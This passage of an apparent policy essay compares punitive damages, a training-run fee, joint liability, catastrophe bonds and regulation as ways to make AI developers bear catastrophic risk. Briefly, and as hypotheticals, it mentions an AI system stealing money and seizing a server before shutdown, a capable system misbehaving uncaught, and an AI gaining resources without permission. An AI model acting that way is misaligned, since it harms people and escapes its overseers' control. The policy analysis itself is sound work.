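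A rare warning accident is nearly as bad, because the award grows as its probability q shrinks. In the example, a developer with $200 billion can pay in full only if q is at least 1 in 2,000. If extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion and its chance is one in a million, N is $80 billion, and the same developer is judgment-proof again unless q is at least 40 percent.

Weil told AXRP that the scheme doesn't need many warning accidents. If developers believe that each dangerous system will probably cause one before it causes a catastrophe, they will take precautions in advance and may never pay anything. One of his examples of such an accident is an AI system that steals money and takes over a server before its operators shut it down. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried that a very capable system would either behave well or misbehave without being caught. Weil answered that a system with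 narrow or short-term goals might not mind being caught, but he agreed that other policies are necessary for any kind of catastrophe that is unlikely to be preceded by a warning accident. That probably includes the release of an engineered virus, which could be the first sign that anyone had misused a model.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a developer that took reasonable care would be guilty of neither. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards with a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages above single digits would satisfy due process, and the ratio in the example is 100 to 1. Weil thinks judges are unlikely to allow such awards on their own. For decades they have ignored a similar argument for multiplying damages when injurers often escape detection. A state legislature could drop the recklessness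 requirement, and a statute that warned developers in advance might satisfy the Supreme Court.

Juries would hear experts disagree about the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen, so their awards could be erratic. Weil isn't very worried by this, because a developer deciding whether to release a model cares about the average award. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula, in which damages rise steeply with the number of items an accident matches on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and doubts that a court could answer yes or no to a question such as whether a system was improving itself.

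Trout raises the more practical objection that developers might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety research. If $10 billion were at stake after a warning accident, a legal team that halved the chance of an award would be worth $5 billion.

Weil's scheme also loses one of the main advantages of ordinary liability. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, explains that to tax a risky activity, the state has to estimate the expected harm, whereas a court only has to measure harm that happened. To set N, a court has to estimate the expected harm too. It does this after the accident, with evidence a tax authority would not have had, but Weil says the court should use only what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the model.

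### A government fee for each training run

Trout would have the risk estimated in advance. Under his plan, the US government would promise to cover AI disasters, and every developer above a certain size would have to pay a fee for this coverage before each training run. The government has covered nuclear accidents and terrorism in a similar way. Trout argues that the government already bears the risk of AI disasters, because it can't credibly refuse to help the victims, so it might as well charge developers for that risk. The coverage would be worthless in the case of extinction, where the fee would only act as a tax on risk.

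The fee would depend on "effective compute", the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for how efficient the methods are. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be. It would also survey experts, including the developers, perhaps once a year, to estimate how likely each disaster is.

Experts may not answer such a survey honestly or think hard about it, and nobody can check their answers against a record of past catastrophes. Trout would therefore pay them according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. Experts earn the most for answers that prove more common than the group predicted.

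Suppose 100 experts say whether a certain model has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. On average they predict that 20 percent will say yes, but 35 percent do. Those who said yes score ln(35/20), or about 0.56. Those who said no score ln(65/80), or about −0.21. (The predictions earn a separate score for accuracy.)

Experts do better by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen worrying test results will expect other experts to have seen them too, and will expect those who haven't to underestimate how many have. So this expert should expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. This holds only if most of the others also answer honestly.

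Developers have a reason to lie, because a low estimate would reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. The developer would then have a reason to tell the truth about its rivals, or even to exaggerate. He also suggests having independent experts greatly outnumber developers, fining anyone who colludes, and barring participants from running their own polls just before the official one.

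The method rewards honest opinions, which may still be wrong. If every expert makes the same mistake, they will all report it honestly.

The fee's effect on precaution depends on how closely it follows each developer's risk. The table uses the $100 trillion accident again, with the fee replacing liability.

| What the developer faces | Precaution ($ millions) | Accident probability | Fee ($ millions) |
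|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only, with $200 billion to lose | 219 | 1 in 4,000 | None |
| A fee that follows its own risk exactly | 530 | 1 in 2 million | 50 |
| A fee based on the average risk of five similar developers | 449 | 1 in 400,000 | 250 |
| A fee that treats every risk below 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 10,000 | 265 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |

Even a crude fee produces more care than liability, because the fee covers the whole $100 trillion and liability covers only $200 billion. The last row is probably the most realistic, because few experts could tell a 1 in 400,000 risk from a 1 in 2 million risk, and a developer won't pay for improvements that nobody can detect.

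Trout criticises the fees nuclear operators once paid for government cover because they depended on a plant's power output, which gave operators no reason to run their plants more carefully. A fee based only on computing power would have the same flaw, since a developer could reduce it only by training a smaller model. Trout's sample survey question is about how likely a model of a given size is to cause a disaster, so to avoid this flaw the survey would also have to cover each developer's safeguards.

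If experts think the risk is high, the fee effectively bans training. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5 percent. That figure covers AI as a whole, but if the risk were divided equally among 100 training runs and each life were valued at $10 million, the expected harm from each run would be $40 trillion. No developer could pay a fee that large, and on those figures none should go ahead unless its model was worth more than $40 trillion to the world.

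The money would go back into safety research through a matching method called quadratic financing. The total funding for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that receives $5 million from one developer gets no match, but if five developers give $1 million each, the government adds $20 million, for a total of $25 million. The method therefore favours research that many developers find useful. A developer could cheat by splitting its contribution under several names or by agreeing with others to support each other's projects.

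Trout was still recommending that the government charge risk-based premiums for uninsurable disasters in his December 2025 article.

### Making competitors pay

Friedman would make AI companies jointly responsible for catastrophes. If one caused more damage than it could pay for, the others would have to cover the rest. American states already do something similar with insurers, whose guaranty associations pay policyholders when a member fails.

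Suppose five developers have $200 billion each, and one of them causes a $1 trillion accident. All five pay their $200 billion, so the victims receive the full $1 trillion and every developer goes bankrupt.

The developer that caused the accident would lose no more than before, so on its own it would still spend only $219 million on precaution, leaving a 0.025 percent chance of the accident. Spending another $80.5 million would cut the chance to 0.005 percent. That would reduce the developer's expected losses by only $40 million, less than the added cost, but it would reduce its four competitors' expected losses by a total of $160 million. The competitors therefore have good reason to press for the extra precaution, or even to pay for it.

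Each competitor would also like the others to pay the developer to take the precaution. The developer would need $40.5 million to make it worthwhile, and each competitor stands to save only $40 million, so none would pay the whole amount alone. Any two of them could split it and gain. With five companies, an agreement seems possible. It would be harder with fifty, since each would have less at stake and less chance of changing the outcome.

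Friedman expects developers to sign safety agreements, pay for outside audits and share tools for controlling AI systems. They might also form mutual insurers, as many large American law firms have. But developers might not want competitors to see their secrets, including through a mutual's inspections.

Safety agreements also give competitors an excuse to meet. They could use the meetings to fix prices, agree on weak standards or keep out a new company by declaring it unsafe. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under existing antitrust law but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. If the exemption also covered decisions about who may enter the market or when to release a model, it would be hard to tell whether companies were being cautious or colluding to limit competition.

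The companies would also share an interest in avoiding a finding of liability. Competitors today might help the victims' lawyers after an accident, but they would help the defence if they had to pay $800 billion between them. Friedman recognises that the plan depends on good liability law, because competitors have little to fear if courts rarely hold anyone liable.

Friedman would set each company's share by its riskiness, using a formula based on things like computing power, the number of parameters in its models and revenue from AI. These measure the size of a company's business much better than how careful it is. A developer that doubled its testing would still owe the same share of the cost of a competitor's accident.

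The plan could also make the responsible company less careful. Friedman's main safeguard is that the others pay only after that company has run out of money. But he considers having them pay earlier if the company's failure would hurt everyone, for example if the company was close to a breakthrough in safety. If the others took over the payments after the company had paid $50 billion, a developer with $200 billion would spend $150 million on precaution instead of $219 million, and the accident would become four times as likely. Friedman suggests treating the others' payments as loans to the company, which would restore much of its incentive to be careful if it survived long enough to repay them.

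Even together, five developers with $200 billion each could pay only a sixteenth of a $16 trillion loss. Joint liability adds no direct incentive to prevent extinction, but it could still help if competitors worried about a $1 trillion accident insist on precautions that also make extinction less likely.

### Catastrophe bonds

Financial markets hold far more money than insurers do, and they already cover some of the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes through catastrophe bonds. An insurer sells the bond to investors, and a separate company holds their money as collateral. The investors earn high interest, called the coupon, and get their money back when the bond ends. If a specified disaster happens first, they lose some or all of it.

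AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI developers, with possible limits on who may operate without it. Unlike with the bonds in the earlier sections, investors provide the collateral for a catastrophe bond, so the developer loses none of it after an accident.

The developer's incentive therefore has to come from the coupon. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of the collateral each year. Because the risk is new and uncertain, they would also want a premium of four to six times that amount, for a total of 10 to 14 percent. At 12 percent, the developer would pay $12 million a year on a $100 million bond.

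Suppose the developer halves the chance of a disaster, so that the expected loss falls to 1 percent. If the coupon falls in proportion, to 6 percent, the developer saves $6 million a year. With a $100 million cash deposit it would save only $1 million, so the coupon provides six times the incentive of a deposit of the same size. The advantage is a little smaller if the developer could have paid the claims itself, because the investors' money would then cover claims the developer would otherwise have paid. But the coupon, like an insurance premium, falls only if investors can see the precautions.

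The proposal would tie part of the coupon to an independent safety score, the Catastrophic Risk Index. The index would draw on the work of groups that already test models, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Like a credit rating, it would put a price on a developer's safety practices. It would also share the weakness of credit ratings, because a developer gains as much from improving its score as from improving its safety.

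The bond also needs a trigger, a rule for deciding when investors lose their money. A court judgment against the developer is accurate but may take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources without permission, is quicker, but someone has to choose the event before knowing what a catastrophe will look like. A trigger based on total AI losses across the industry avoids arguments about blame, but it makes each developer's coupon depend largely on what the others do. The proposal would combine the first two, so that the measurable event would freeze the collateral and a court's decision would release it.

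The amounts are small. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, the coupons would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. The market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within a few years. Even if five developers shared $5 billion equally and the coupon tracked each one's risk perfectly, each would act as though it had about $6 billion more to lose. That would matter to a small start-up but hardly at all to a developer with $200 billion.

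Like the premium on a policy with a low limit, the coupon would give a developer no reason to reduce the damage from a very large disaster, even in a larger market. Investors would also demand no extra return for the risk of extinction, since the collateral would be no use to them afterwards. The proposal's backers expect the bonds to make extinction less likely, but as with Weil's punitive damages, this happens only if the precautions that prevent smaller disasters also reduce the risk of extinction.

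### Safety rules and licences

Rules that directly require precautions don't depend on how much a company could pay after an accident. Efficient precaution against the $100 trillion accident costs $530 million, and a developer with $200 billion would save at most $311 million by ignoring a rule that required it. A $2 billion fine would be enough to make the developer comply if violations had a one in four chance of being caught. The developer can afford that fine, and the regulator can collect it before an accident happens.

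In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983; journal version 1984) lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better. Liability is favored if companies know more about their risks than the regulator does, and regulation if companies can't pay for the harm or are unlikely to be sued. The fourth factor is the cost of running each system.

Shavell (1983) expresses this mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. In the model, companies differ in how much harm they could do. Each company knows its own potential harm, but the regulator knows only the distribution across companies, so it has to set one standard for all. The best standard suits the average company, so it is too strict for the safer ones and too lenient for the more dangerous ones.

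Suppose one developer's worst accident would cost $20 billion and another's $180 billion, and the regulator can't tell which is which. The average is $100 billion, so the best single standard is again $184.4 million. The table compares that standard with liability, using the same accident-probability formula as before.

| Policy | Precaution by the safer developer ($ millions) | Precaution by the more dangerous developer ($ millions) | Average total cost to society ($ millions) |
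|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for both | 184.4 | 184.4 | 234.4 |
| Liability, if each has only $10 billion | 69.3 | 69.3 | 569.3 |
| Liability, if each can pay in full but victims sue only half the time | 69.3 | 179.2 | 224.2 |
| The same liability, plus a rule requiring $104 million | 104.0 | 179.2 | 216.6 |

Liability does much worse than regulation if the developers have only $10 billion. If they can pay in full, it does slightly better, even when only half of the victims sue, because each developer responds to its own risk. The best policy in that case combines liability with a fairly low standard. The standard corrects the safer developer's precautions, and liability makes the more dangerous developer do more than the standard requires.

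Shavell proves that this generally holds when liability still has a reasonable effect. When companies can pay for very little of the harm, liability adds nothing to regulation, because no company would do more than the rule requires. Losses that no one can pay for are the extreme case. In an extension of the model, regulation also helps if the government knows about a danger that companies underestimate.

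Regulation works only if the regulator knows what to require. Shavell assumes a regulator who knows how well precautions work and lacks only the details of each company, but nobody yet knows which precautions would make a very advanced AI system safe. Weil argues in the AXRP interview that a court or an insurer has to estimate how large the risk is, while a regulator must also know what to do about it. Friedman adds that rules go out of date, for example when a regulator audits only models above a fixed size and smaller ones become dangerous.

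Legal scholars disagree about whether liability or regulation should come first. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers put other people at risk. Weil has a good case for losses that someone can pay, but his remedy for extinction risk depends on a court estimating that risk accurately and on an accident that may never happen.

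A licence is stronger than a rule about precautions because the regulator can refuse it, which stops projects that are too dangerous even when the developer is careful. Weil distrusts a simple yes or no from the government. He would have the regulator estimate the worst harm a model could do and let the developer release the model if an insurer would cover that amount. This works up to the limit of what insurers can pay, which Weil put at about $10 billion for existing policies. A model that could do $100 trillion of harm could never get the insurance, so the regulator's estimate of the worst case would still decide whether it could be released.

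### What each method needs, and who can avoid it

All five methods need some estimate of a danger that has never occurred, but they need different facts, and different companies could escape them.

| Method | What someone has to know | Who could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages | The risk of catastrophe when the developer trained or released the model, and whether the small accident had the same causes | A developer whose models give no warning, or that can't pay the award |
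| Government fee | The chance and cost of each disaster, for each developer | A developer just below the size limit, or one whose real risk is worse than experts can see |
| Shared liability | Which companies belong to the industry, and how risky each one is | The whole industry, if courts find nobody liable or the loss exceeds the pool |
| Catastrophe bonds | The chance of the trigger, and an event that reliably marks a catastrophe | A developer that issues no bond, or that improves its safety score without becoming safer |
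| Rules and licences | Which precautions work, or which models are too dangerous to release | A developer that hides what it does from inspectors |

A rule is the only one of these that can work without a numerical estimate of the risk. A regulator can require developers to protect their models from theft without knowing whether theft would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. With the fee, the government doesn't need to know which precautions work, as long as experts can tell when a developer has become safer. The government could therefore use rules to require the precautions that people already understand and a fee to encourage developers to find new ones.

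Foreign developers could avoid any of these measures. An American fee doesn't apply to a model trained in China, and an American court can't easily seize a Chinese company's assets, although the United States could make paying the fee a condition of selling there. A government that charges its own developers for the risk of extinction also bears the whole cost of slowing them down, while the rest of the world gets most of the benefit. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines international funds for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries as possible models for a shared scheme. It finds that rivalry between countries makes agreement difficult and doesn't propose a specific design.
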